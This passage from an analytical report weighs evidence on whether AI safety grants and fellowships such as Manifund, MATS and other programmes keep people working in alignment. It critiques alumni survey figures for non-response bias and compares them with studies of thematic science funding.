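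The closure may make a follow-up harder because the managers who knew the grantees are moving on. The outgoing lead wrote that grants to individuals were among those that took disproportionate time and created legal risk for the fund's parent organisation. EA Funds has started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which will also support individuals. It promises regular public reports that include an assessment of impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. Those reports are meant to cover the new fund's grants, so following up on the old ones would take a separate decision.

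### Manifund's regrants

Manifund gives experts, whom it calls regrantors, budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 and lets them choose which projects to support. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants worth $5.1 million, made by 22 regrantors to 201 projects. The average grant is about $15,000, although several regrantors often contribute to the same project. Much of the money goes to organisations, but in September 2025 one person received $32,000 for a three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering. Manifund publishes the amounts and many of the regrantors' reasons, but no figures on what recipients did afterwards.

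In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Jesse Richardson discussed three earlier grants that he considered especially good and said that others had been a poorer fit. He had recently joined Manifund's staff, was writing partly to attract donors to the next round, and described his opinions as "low-confidence hot takes". His three favourites, out of 201 projects, can't show how often such grants work.

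His first example is the most relevant. In late 2023 four regrantors gave Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues $143,200 to find out whether "developmental interpretability" was worth pursuing. This approach tries to understand neural networks by studying how abrupt changes during training create structure inside them. The team later founded a research group called Timaeus, published several papers and received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

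Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received the later money anyway. He credited Manifund with getting the group started several months sooner and with more financial security. Hoogland, however, was "pretty sure" that the early grant had played a significant role in securing the later ones, because other funders could see who had backed the work. Both could be right, since a public endorsement may help a good team without being essential. Richardson's estimate is a little more convincing, because he was conceding a point against his own employer, while Hoogland has an obvious reason to be generous to an early supporter.

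Even on Hoogland's account, the team was already working on alignment before the grant. Evan Hubinger, one of the regrantors, had mentored Hoogland at MATS, and the team had run a conference on its approach earlier in 2023. The grant may well have kept them working on it together, and Timaeus continued after its first grant by finding another alignment funder.

Richardson's other two favourites are less informative. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, received $37,000 and grew from two part-time staff to a team of six, but it doesn't do alignment research. Gavin Leech received $9,000 from two regrantors to update his survey of the field, which he had first written without their help. He later became a Manifund regrantor, so he has stayed in the field.

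A fairer test would use Manifund's full public list to look up every individual it has paid to enter the field. This would avoid relying on selected examples, and the regrantors' comments would help identify who was new. It would still be early to judge many of them. The three-month career change funded in September 2025, for example, would have ended around December, less than a year ago.

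## Alumni of MATS and eight other fellowships

Former fellows should be easier to track than individuals who received small grants, because each programme has a list of names, a common end date for each cohort, and staff who usually know where many former fellows went. MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers, has published several sets of figures on its alumni.

MATS began as a pilot with five people. Ryan Kidd, one of the five and now MATS's co-executive director, told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that they all came from an introductory course on AI safety, joined a part-time reading group and then did two-month research projects. The programme is now much larger and more generous. For summer 2026, MATS offered fellows 12 weeks of mentored research in Berkeley, London or remotely, with a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and free housing and meals.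 About three quarters of fellows then continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

The extension delays the date from which persistence should be measured. A fellow who started in June 2026 and takes a full year's extension will still have MATS funding in August 2027.

### The 2024 survey

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 replies, from 46% of the alumni.

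| Current work | Share of replies | People |
|---|---|---|
| Working or interning on AI alignment or control | 49% | 35 |
| Researching alignment independently | 29% | 21 |
| Working or interning on AI capabilities | 1.4% | 1 |
| Anything else | about 21% | about 15 |

Control research aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are not aligned, and capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful. MATS published only the percentages, so the head counts are calculated from them.

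The 78% of alumni usually reported as having stayed is the sum of this table's top two rows. It includes interns, who may have had only a few months of work ahead of them, and excludes some people who hadn't clearly left. One was a postdoc researching other subjects who still thought about alignment in their spare time. Another planned to keep working on AI policy in the US government, which many funders would count as a success, although it isn't alignment research.

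Of those who replied to the survey, 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on LessWrong. Alignment researchers publish serious work there, but posts don't have to pass peer review. The question covered anything published "during or since" the programme, so the 68% would include someone who wrote up a summer project and never returned to the subject.

The answers are better evidence that MATS produced research. Of those asked, 78% said the publication possibly or probably would not have happened without the programme. These are the respondents' own guesses, and people tend to judge a programme generously if they enjoyed it.

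Since MATS, 54% of the 72 respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer, so at most 25 respondents reported getting a job this way. The rest were not necessarily looking for work, since some had gone back to a doctorate or started an organisation.

These figures aren't persistence rates as defined earlier, because MATS pooled four cohorts with very different follow-up windows. When the survey arrived, people from the first programme had been out for about two years, while some from summer 2023 may only just have finished an extension. Two years is long enough for savings and a first grant to run out, but a few months isn't, so the pooled figure probably overstates persistence in the older cohorts. Separate figures for each cohort would have been more useful but very noisy, with about 18 replies in each.

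### The alumni who did not reply

The more serious problem is that most alumni didn't answer. Their absence may produce non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. We can't correct for it without knowing what the others are doing, but we can work out how much it could matter:

1. If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in total, and about 85 did not reply.
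2. Of the 72 who replied, 56 were working on alignment, either in a job or independently.
3. If all 85 of the others had left the field, 56 of 157 stayed, or about 36%.
4. If all 85 had stayed, 141 of 157 did, or about 90%.

Both extremes are very unlikely. Alumni who have left the field have less reason to fill in a long form about their alignment career, so the true rate is probably below 78%. If alumni who didn't reply stayed at half the rate of those who did, the overall rate would be about 57%.

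The corrections to the report contain a small clue about the missing people. MATS first put the share of alumni working on capabilities at 7%, then cut it to 1.4%. Two of the five people behind the original figure had not completed the programme in the period under study. Two more answered in September 2024, after MATS had collected the data for its statistics. Adding those two back would give 3 of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS rejected that figure as misleading because it would still leave out several other alumni who had also replied late.

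MATS's arithmetic was correct, but two of the three eligible alumni who said they worked on capabilities were in the late group. Survey researchers sometimes use late replies to guess how people who never replied would have answered. Two people are very weak evidence, but they suggest that the first 72 answers came disproportionately from alumni who had stayed in alignment.

Even a complete count wouldn't show how many alumni would have worked on alignment without MATS. In the survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Someone willing to work unpaid for a summer was probably committed to alignment before arriving. MATS also asked the 63 fellows of the following programme, in winter 2023–24, what they might have done instead. Respondents could choose several options. Independent alignment research without a mentor was chosen by 24%, and a job at a technology company outside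 alignment by 21%. So perhaps at least a quarter of them would have attempted alignment research anyway.

Anyone with access to the application forms could compare fellows with rejected applicants. Kidd put the acceptance rate at about 15%, which would mean about 550 rejected applicants for a cohort of 98 fellows. Kidd said many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. Kidd also thought an independent analysis by a capable team was "obviously to be preferred" to an internal one. Such a team could start by looking up the applicants whom mentors had nearly chosen.

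### Independent research on short grants

The 29% doing independent research are the hardest to interpret. If they are not counted as having stayed, the share of respondents who stayed falls from 78% to 49%, and the bounds for all alumni fall to between 22% and 76%.

MATS didn't ask how these people were supporting themselves. Some may have been living on savings, and many probably had the kind of short grant that the Long-Term Future Fund used to make. People on such grants are certainly still working on alignment, but they have no post or employer, so another short grant is weak evidence of lasting capacity.

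There is some evidence of what happens next in a review of an early extension. From April to July 2024, 36 fellows continued their research for four months, and MATS required them to find their own funding, which generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. Eighteen of them answered questions about five months after it ended:

- 11 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, and another 4 (22%) were doing some work related to it.
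- 6 (33%) were independent researchers, the most common occupation.
- 4 (22%) were doing a doctorate.
- 3 (17%) had no work.

The review gives two different figures for how many had joined an established organisation, 6% in one place and about 17% in another. Since only half the cohort replied, the share of all 36 working full-time on safety could be from 31% to 81%.

This was also a select group. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied, and each of the 36 had won an outside grant, a mentor's endorsement and a good score for their research plan. Even so, three of the 18 who answered were out of work five months later. MATS called that a partial failure of its own preparation and blamed thin backup plans, gaps in technical skill, and too few jobs for the number of people who wanted them.

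The shortage may also explain much of the independent research in the 2024 survey. Kidd told Haimes that in the summer of 2022 "everyone" moved to the San Francisco Bay Area while money was plentiful, and that "very few people got jobs". Fellows from the first programmes were leaving MATS around then. Some would have become independent because they preferred it, but others would have taken a salaried job if offered one. A high rate of independent work may therefore reflect both alumni's commitment and a lack of jobs in the field.

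Independent research often wears people down. Most of the extension fellows considering it worried about its stability. One respondent to the 2024 survey had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short grants "too stressful for me now that I've tried it". Another called independent research gruelling and lonely, and credited the friends made at MATS with keeping them committed. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, an archive of his forum posts, Kidd agreed with a critic that fellows shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early. He wanted some to have one or two years to explore "without 6-month grant timelines looming over them". The funded extension of up to a year partly provides this.

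These researchers arguably deserve more credit, since they have usually turned down better-paid work and somebody has judged their research worth supporting. Some of their projects also grow into organisations, as Timaeus did. But the decision to fund them may not be very independent of MATS. Kidd told Haimes that MATS had tried to reproduce how Open Philanthropy made decisions, and had built its mentor selection committee around the experts the funder consulted. He also said that alumni do well partly because they leave with references from top advisers. A grant to a former fellow may therefore reflect the same people's opinion twice.

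### The claim that 80% work in safety

MATS has more recently reported higher figures, without the underlying data. In its call for summer 2026, it said that it had trained 446 fellows over four years and that "about 80%" of alumni now worked directly in AI safety or security. Multiplying the two gives about 357 people, which is probably too many. In an earlier call, for the programme with an application deadline in October 2025, MATS gave the same 80% only for alumni who had graduated before 2025. That restriction is sensible, since many later fellows would still have been in an extension, but MATS dropped it in the newer call.

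MATS doesn't explain in either call how it arrived at the number. It most likely came from a separate effort to trace each person. Kidd wrote after the 2024 survey that MATS was researching where every alumnus had ended up, since the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. If MATS found nearly everybody, the 80% would be much better evidence than the survey's 78%, and it would mean that people who didn't answer the survey had stayed about as often as those who did. If MATS left out everyone it couldn't find, the 80% has the same problem as the survey, because the missing people may have stayed at a different rate.

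The categories have also changed. The survey covered alignment and control, while the calls cover "safety/security", and MATS now trains people in governance and security too. Someone who protects a company's computers from intruders could be counted in the 80% without ever having worked on alignment. The broader category suits a funder worried about AI risk in general, but it makes the 80% an upper estimate of how many alumni stay in alignment.

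In a forum discussion, someone who wrote of "our alumni" and was apparently on MATS's staff said the programme's "longitudinal" career data showed 8 alumni in safety jobs for every 1 in capabilities. They gave no counts or dates. If the ratio comes from the same data as the 80% figure, about 10% of alumni work on capabilities, compared with 1.4% in the survey. Counting only people with jobs or internships, the survey's ratio of safety to capabilities was 35 to 1.

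Some of the gap may be due to chance, because the survey's figure depends on a single person. Alumni may also have moved into capabilities since 2024, when the companies had fewer jobs. But we would also expect a gap if people who joined capabilities teams had been less willing to answer a survey about their alignment careers. In that case, tracing alumni one by one has found people the survey missed.

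Other sources repeat these numbers without adding evidence. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with Kidd, describes MATS as having about 446 alumni "at nearly every AI safety organization you can name". The host is a donor to MATS and discloses that MATS also sponsors the podcast. He had no separate data, so his endorsement is not further evidence for the count.

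*Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned web page, analyses what it describes as a 2025 alumni survey with 123 replies. Its figures are best left out altogether, because its origin is unconfirmed and its text contradicts its own table. According to the text, alumni credited MATS with connections more often than with skills, but skills come first in the table.

### Nine fellowships on LinkedIn

The broadest dataset comes from outside the programmes. For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had attended at least one of nine fellowships and recorded which of them had done another fellowship before or after.

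| Fellowship | People | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

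The rows add up to more than 647, probably because some people attended two of the nine programmes and are counted in both rows. Several programmes have little to do with alignment research. GovAI and IAPS concentrate on AI governance, Talos places people in European policy jobs, and Tarbell trains journalists.

In total, 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one beforehand and 72 (11.1%) had done one afterwards, so 13 people must have done at least three fellowships, with one before and one after.

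Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, which he said put the average fellowship on par with MATS. He warned readers not to rely on this figure because he had produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgment to decide what counted as AI safety. When a reader asked for his definition, he said he hadn't had a formal one. He considered the result "directional".

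His other main caveat is that the data cover only the 647 people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay estimated that they make up between a third and a half of all alumni. Eighty per cent of 647 is about 518 people. By the same arithmetic as for the MATS survey, the true share of alumni in AI safety lies between 40% and 90% if the sample is half of all alumni, and between 27% and 93% if it is a third.

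A reader pointed out that Clay had found only 218 MATS alumni, while MATS claimed 446. Some of the missing people may have left the field and removed MATS from their profiles because it meant nothing to their new employers. Others may be senior enough in AI safety to have removed it to avoid unwanted messages. The reader thought the first explanation more likely, in which case the 80% figure would be too high.

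The sample also includes people who were still in a fellowship when Clay collected the data. They would count as working in AI safety almost by definition, which raises the 80% again. Including them also lowers the 11.1%, since they couldn't have done a later fellowship yet.

Further analysis of the dataset could answer the question better. Clay left open what share of alumni were still in the field one, two and three years after their fellowship, but he called the steps to find out quite straightforward and offered to share the raw data on request. He was less hopeful about estimating how many fellows would have entered AI safety anyway. He called that estimate the "golden egg" but had no method for it.

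### Whether a second fellowship is progress

Clay was surprised that more than a tenth of alumni did another fellowship after one that should have led to a job, which didn't seem "enormously efficient" to him. Others disagreed. One reader, who had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, compared doing several fellowships to doing several internships before graduating. A fellowship can also be seen as paying for a career change, which takes some people six months and others three.

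The table gives some support to the optimists. People tend to move in one direction, from ERA and similar programmes to others, and into MATS more often than out of it. The programmes most often linked to MATS were SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ARENA, which generally take people at an earlier stage, so people seem to be advancing from one programme to the next. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* describes one former fellow who became a research scholar at GovAI and then took a job in AI governance at Microsoft. ERA chose her as a success story, so her case isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it does show that a second research position needn't be a sign of failure.

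However, the low rate for MATS is partly due to how the programme works. Three quarters of its fellows stay on for an extension, which serves the same purpose as a second fellowship elsewhere. Clay's table counts someone who spends three months at ERA and then six at Pivotal as having done another fellowship, but not a MATS fellow who spends the same nine months in one programme. Pivotal now offers extensions of up to six months too, and accepted about 90% of extension applicants in its last cohort, so its rate may fall for the same reason.

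There is also direct evidence that some people return because they have no better option. According to the review of the 2024 extension, a few fellows were wondering whether to join MATS again as their "best, realistic option". In the 2024 survey, 39% of the alumni who responded said job recommendations would help them. A reader of Clay's post wondered how many people return mainly for the money and would be better off with a grant.

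An evaluator could check what people who took a second fellowship were doing a year after their last one. If most had research posts, the extra training looks worthwhile, but if most had gone back to their old occupations, the second fellowship only postponed their departure. Until that year has passed, a person's outcome is censored, meaning it isn't known yet. Counting someone in a second fellowship as having stayed would credit the first programme for work that another programme is funding.

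### Other programmes' figures

Few other programmes have published anything comparable. ERA's page lists a selection of alumni who are doing relevant work but doesn't give the total number of alumni, so we can't calculate what share they make up. Pivotal reports 129 alumni across seven cohorts, few enough for one person to look up online in a week or two. The pilot of OpenAI's fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026), so a one-year follow-up can't begin before February 2028.

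Anthropic gives the clearest figure, saying that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined it full-time to work on AI safety. It says others do safety work elsewhere but doesn't say how many, so the share who stayed in the field could be anything from 35% to 100%. The 35% is high for a single employer, but it's hard to compare with figures from other fellowships because Anthropic's program works partly as a long job interview. Fellows work closely with its researchers, who can then hire the ones they like.

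### Whether a job at an AI company counts

Anthropic's figure also leaves open whether those people have stayed in alignment. The available numbers on moves to AI companies are rough, and they mix jobs on safety teams with other jobs. Kidd says that in the 2024 survey, alumni on the safety teams of the big AI companies generally ticked "alignment/control", and some also ticked "capabilities". Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the people in his data, or around 30, worked at the leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

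A company safety job is better evidence of lasting capacity than independent research on a six-month stipend, because the company pays the salary and the work doesn't depend on a philanthropist renewing a grant. Someone doing alignment research at Anthropic or Google DeepMind will still have a job if Coefficient Giving changes its priorities. It would be odd to count independent researchers as lasting capacity and leave out company researchers.

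A company decides what its employees work on, so it can move a safety researcher to a product or close the team. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team in 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Researchers can continue their work elsewhere, as the team's co-leader, Jan Leike, did at Anthropic. A company may also keep results private, and the field then gains less from a researcher than it would if they worked at a university.

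A deeper disagreement is over whether safety work at these companies is distinct from capabilities work. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, also makes it a better product. Critics of the fellowships argue that much of the alumni's safety work helps the companies build more powerful systems sooner. If they're right, the 8 to 1 ratio understates the flow of people into capabilities, because some of the alumni counted under safety belong under capabilities.

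Defenders reply that each addition to the safety field matters more because the field is so much smaller. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sends 500 people to each side, the ratio falls from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1, which the defenders see as an improvement. The MATS commenter who gave the 8 to 1 figure thought that a programme could break even with one new safety researcher for every hundred in capabilities. This very strong claim depends on how much harm an extra capabilities researcher does, which nobody has measured. Neither argument shows that alumni keep working on alignment, since a programme could do good overall while losing many of them to capabilities teams.

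Persistence should be measured by the work people do, not by who employs them. A researcher on a company's alignment team counts as having stayed, while one who trains its next commercial model counts as having left. Evaluators should count the cases in between separately so that readers can add them to either group. MATS could do this better than anyone. In 2024, when a reader asked what share of alumni had gone to the big AI companies in any role, Kidd said that MATS was tracing everyone and would share the results separately. The 2025 call gives only a combined total of "200+" alumni at organisations including Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit METR.

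## Public grants on set topics in other sciences

No alignment funder seems to have published a comparison between the people it funded and the people it turned down. Researchers who study science funding have made such comparisons for public grants in medicine, energy, physics and engineering. Most of their work concerns thematic grants, where the funder sets the subject and scientists compete to work on it, much as in an alignment call. The alternative is a researcher-proposed grant, where scientists choose the subject themselves.

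These studies measure how far a person's papers moved towards the funder's subject, and sometimes whether they moved back. This differs from a persistence rate, which measures whether people are still in a field.

### Measuring a change of topic

Topic similarity is a score for how close a researcher's work is to the subject of a grant, computed from the text of the papers and the text of the grant or call. In the simplest version, a program counts how often each word occurs in the two texts and treats the counts as the coordinates of two arrows, *a* and *b*. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

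*similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)*

The top line multiplies the two counts for each word and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the arrows. Two texts with no words in common score 0, and two that use the same words in the same proportions score 1.

Suppose a call for battery research uses "battery" three times, "electrode" once and "enzyme" never. A biochemist's earlier paper never uses "battery" but uses "electrode" once and "enzyme" three times, so its similarity to the call is 0.10. After the call, she writes a paper with the same counts except that it mentions "battery" once, and the score rises to 0.38. She is still mainly an enzyme researcher, but her work has moved towards the call's topic. Real versions of this measure use thousands of words, give less weight to common ones, and average the scores of everything a person published in a year.

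New wording can raise the score as much as a new project can. If the biochemist had added a sentence about batteries to an unchanged enzyme project, her score would have risen by the same amount.

Some researchers avoid this problem by using citations. A program sorts papers into topics according to which papers cite each other, and the researchers check what share of a scientist's papers falls into each topic before and after a grant. But the result depends on how finely the program divides up science. The proportion of scientists who count as changing topic rises from almost none with ten broad topics to almost all with several thousand.

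Under either method, a grantee's papers may move towards the subject for reasons that have nothing to do with the grant. Funders often pick subjects that are already becoming popular, and in that case plenty of scientists without a grant will be moving the same way. Evaluators deal with this by matching. For each grantee they look for one or more scientists who resembled the grantee before the award, for example in field, career length, number of papers and earlier topics. Then they calculate:

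*effect = (grantee's score after − before) − (matched scientist's score after − before)*

If the biochemist went from 0.10 to 0.38 and her match went from 0.12 to 0.22, the effect is 0.28 minus 0.10, or 0.18. The subtraction removes any trend they share.

Matching can only account for what a database records. Two biochemists can have nearly identical publication lists even though one has spent the past year reading about batteries and will apply for a battery grant. Comparing grant recipients with rejected applicants avoids this particular problem.

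### Thematic grants against researcher-proposed grants

The British study *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions* (Madsen and Nielsen, 2024) has the clearest sample, with 10,475 recipients of thematic and researcher-proposed grants in physics, engineering and bioscience. Madsen and Nielsen statistically matched recipients of the two grant types, sorted their papers into topics by citation, and compared each person's mix of topics before, during and after the grant. People with thematic grants changed their topics more than comparable people with researcher-proposed grants, but both groups tended to go back towards their earlier topics when the funding ended.

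Everyone in that sample had won a grant, so the comparison can show what happens when the funder instead of the scientist chooses the subject, but not the effect of getting a grant. Its main weakness is that scientists choose which kind of grant to apply for. Those who like changing subjects may be drawn to thematic calls, and their earlier publications might not reveal that preference.

Even researchers who had proposed their own subject tended to return to their old interests after the grant. So dropping a subject doesn't show that a grantee took it up only for the money. An alignment grantee who goes back to software verification after three years may have been sincerely interested in alignment.

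The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) in London announced a different result for Norway and Switzerland in February 2026. Its study, *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes*, compared papers that lead scientists published before, during and after thematic grants from the two countries' research councils with papers by scientists with grants for topics they had proposed themselves. It found no clear evidence that thematic grants led to larger or more abrupt changes of subject. Under both kinds of grant, scientists' topics changed gradually and by similar amounts. Papers that credited a thematic grant had a more distinctive focus, but the scientists' wider output shifted much less.

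The trade publication Science|Business reported that thematic calls don't change what scientists study in the longer term. RoRI's claim is narrower, because both groups may still have moved even if people with thematic grants moved no further than people with other grants. RoRI also says that its findings don't suggest targeted funding is ineffective, because the effect depends on the programme and may not show up in publications.

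RoRI's summary gives neither the number of grants in the final analysis nor the size of the shifts. An earlier conference abstract by Brady, Traag and colleagues, *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, described data on 100 thematic programmes with more than 10,000 grants and 70 other programmes with more than 80,000. Those counts include a Danish foundation that the final summary doesn't mention, so the published result probably rests on fewer grants.

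An alignment funder could copy the method described in the abstract. The team assigned every paper to a topic, using a classification with over 4,000 categories, according to RoRI's *Research funding landscape analysis*. They then estimated how likely each lead scientist was to publish in a topic before and after the grant, and took the difference. Most scientists have no papers in most of these topics, so a single paper can look like a large change. To account for this, the team used a statistical correction that shrinks changes based on little data. They also compared the changes under thematic grants with the ordinary rate of change under other grants, since scientists often change topics without any steering.

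At that stage Brady and colleagues reported "a close alignment between publishing practices and targeted research funding" as an initial result. This and the later summary can both be true, although they sound contradictory. If a water programme funds people who already study water, their papers will match the programme closely both before and after they get the money.

### Energy grants and newcomers

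The strongest evidence that a funder can draw new scientists into a subject comes from American energy research. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared the papers of scientists funded by the US Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation with those of matched scientists. After funding, the grantees' research moved closer to the grant's topic than their matches' research did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, a Department of Energy agency that explicitly tries to bring new scientists into clean energy. General calls from the National Science Foundation's regular directorates had a smaller effect.

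ARPA-E is the nearest parallel to an alignment call that invites people who have never considered the subject. Popp and colleagues take their result to mean that such efforts can succeed, and that seems right for attracting people. The result is weaker evidence that people stay. Some of the increase is nearly automatic, because grantees who do the promised work will publish papers about it, and those papers don't show what the grantees will work on afterward.

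ARPA-E's lead over the other programmes may also be partly due to where its grantees started. A solar-cell specialist whose work already scores 0.80 against a solar call has much less room to move closer than an outsider who starts at 0.10. An agency that selects outsiders would therefore record larger shifts even if it were no better than other agencies at persuading people to change topics. This hardly matters to a funder whose aim is to find newcomers, but it makes the size of the shift a poor way to rank funders.

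The bigger weakness is the comparison group. The grantees had applied for energy money, while the matched scientists only had similar records. Some of the gap between the two groups could come from whatever led the grantees to apply.

### Winners and rejected applicants

Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science*, could test directly whether grants change what scientists study, because they knew which applicants had been rejected. They studied calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, each meant to strengthen a particular type of research. They compared scientists who won, scientists who were rejected, and similar scientists in the same fields who never applied. After matching them, they measured how similar each person's papers were to the call's topic and how that changed.

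Applicants shifted their research towards the call's topic more than non-applicants did. Funded and rejected applicants shifted at similar rates, with no significant difference. Differences in how much these two groups published after the call did not explain the similarity.

Mancuso and Broström found that rejected applicants made the same move as the winners, without the grant. If they had compared winners only with non-applicants, their results would have resembled those of the American energy study, and it would have been natural to credit the grants. Rejected applicants for alignment grants may also have stayed in the field as often as grantees did, so a count of former grantees who are still in the field would not by itself show that the grants kept them there.

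The result isn't conclusive, and Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have fully separated the effect of the money from the effect of selection. Reviewers may have preferred applicants whose work was already close to the call's topic. Those winners would have had less room to move toward it, so the grants might have influenced their work even if it shifted no more than the losers' did.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, gets around this problem by studying the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research. Most NIH money goes to projects that scientists propose, but the agency also runs competitions that set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject, such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children.

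The way NIH handles applications creates a good comparison group. A panel of experts in one area of science rates the proposals, but the money comes from separate institutes for cancer and other groups of diseases, each with its own budget. Two proposals can get equally good ratings from one panel in the same year, and one is funded while the other isn't because it went to an institute with less to spend. The two applicants differ mainly in luck. Myers compared scientists in this position and found that winners published more than losers, and that their papers were closer to the objectives of the competition. Both differences faded after four to five years.

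That is the best evidence in any of these studies that the money itself changes what people work on, but it is also evidence that the change doesn't last. NIH research grants commonly run for up to five years, so the effect seems to start fading at about the time the grants end, which is when alignment funders would want to start measuring persistence.

However, the gap between winners and losers can close for two reasons. The winners may have gone back to their old subjects, in which case the competition changed their work only temporarily. Or the losers may have found other money and moved towards the new subject, in which case the competition brought forward a change that would have happened anyway, and the subject has gained people from both groups. The British grantees drifted back, which makes the first explanation more likely, but they weren't medical researchers and their funding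 system is different.

### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Myers also estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to change subject. He looked at how scientists' decisions to enter NIH competitions depended on the amount on offer and on how similar the competition's objectives were to their earlier work. The more money scientists pass up on unfamiliar subjects while competing for smaller grants close to their own work, the more it takes to get them to switch.

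By this method, Myers estimated that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to make a 30% change in their research, which he describes as a commonly observed amount of change. None of NIH's common types of grant pays that much. In an earlier draft, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a change of one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small difference, required four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract leaves out both figures and says that even a small change requires a substantial amount of funding "in expectation". Expected funding is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a scientist with a one-in-four chance of winning $2 million can expect only $500,000.

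Scientists' decisions to apply also seem to depend much less on the size of the prize than on the subject. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% of scientists for similarity to a competition raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. A funder that doubles its budget for a subject will probably get applications mostly from people already working on similar subjects.

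Alignment grants are small by these standards. Research projects in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round got about $160,000 on average, 4% of Myers's $4 million, and the Alignment Project's largest awards are £1 million. If the medical figures applied to alignment, neither call could have persuaded many established scientists to take up a distant subject. Both would mostly have attracted people who were close to alignment or already wanted to work on it. That fits the limited evidence on the 2015 grantees, since several of those still in the field were interested in it beforehand.

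But the medical figures probably don't apply directly. A biomedical scientist who changes subject may have to replace equipment, retrain staff and start new experiments, while a philosopher or a theoretical computer scientist mostly needs time to read. The $4 million is also the price of getting someone to switch, and none of these studies estimates the price of getting them to stay.

Myers was surprised to find that virtually no major science funder explicitly pays for scientists to change the focus of their laboratories. He knew of no grant made for that purpose, because funders nearly always expect new results for their money. Alignment funders have something similar in the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for career changes. These were far below $4 million, but they may have been enough, because many recipients had no laboratory to rebuild and little established career to give up.

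### Why the results differ

Set side by side, the studies disagree less than their headlines do.

| Study | Grants | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and Nielsen | British thematic grants | Researcher-proposed grants | Thematic grantees changed topic more; both groups drifted back |
| RoRI | Norwegian and Swiss thematic grants | Researcher-proposed grants | Gradual change, similar in both groups |
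| Popp and colleagues | US energy grants | Matched scientists | Grantees moved closer to the grant topic, most of all under ARPA-E |
| Mancuso and Broström | Swedish thematic grants | Rejected applicants and non-applicants | Applicants moved more than non-applicants; winners and losers moved alike |
| Myers | US medical competitions | Equally rated losers | Winners moved closer; the difference faded after four to five years |

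Only Myers gives a number of years for the shift. The published summaries of the other four studies give its direction but not its size, so the effects can't be compared on one scale.

The choice of comparison group explains much of the difference between these studies. American energy grantees moved further than similar scientists, but so did Swedish applicants, whether or not they won. The Swedish study therefore suggests that some or all of the effect in the American energy study could come from the kind of person who applies. The comparison group can't explain why Myers found that winners moved further than losers and Mancuso and Broström didn't, since both studies compared winners with rejected applicants. Myers's design is stronger on this point because his winners and losers had equally good ratings. Both findings could also be right if rejected Swedish scientists found it easier than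 rejected American ones to get money for the same idea elsewhere.

The studies also disagree partly because they followed researchers for different lengths of time. Myers and the British study both suggest that a check after the grants end would find much less movement between topics than a check during them.

It is hard to tell what researchers do after a grant ends, though, because one grant often follows another. *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives* (Madsen, 2021) reports that competitive grants in Denmark grew from around 10% to almost 50% of the national research budget, and that some of the best-funded American medical researchers have held more than eight NIH grants at once. Scientists like these are almost never without a grant. When they return to an old subject, they may be following the next funder's priorities as much as their own interests.

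The type of call seems to affect how far researchers first move towards a new topic. ARPA-E's calls moved people further than general ones, and British thematic grants moved people further than researcher-proposed ones. The Norwegian and Swiss results don't fit this pattern, but RoRI points out that funders use the label "targeted" for programmes with very different aims and designs. A Swiss programme on sustainable water management can pay a hydrologist and an economist to apply their usual methods to a shared problem, without either having to change topic much. That would be harder in an NIH competition on childhood brain tumours. None of these studies tests how narrow a call has to be before it moves people, or shows that one type of call keeps them on the new topic longer than another.

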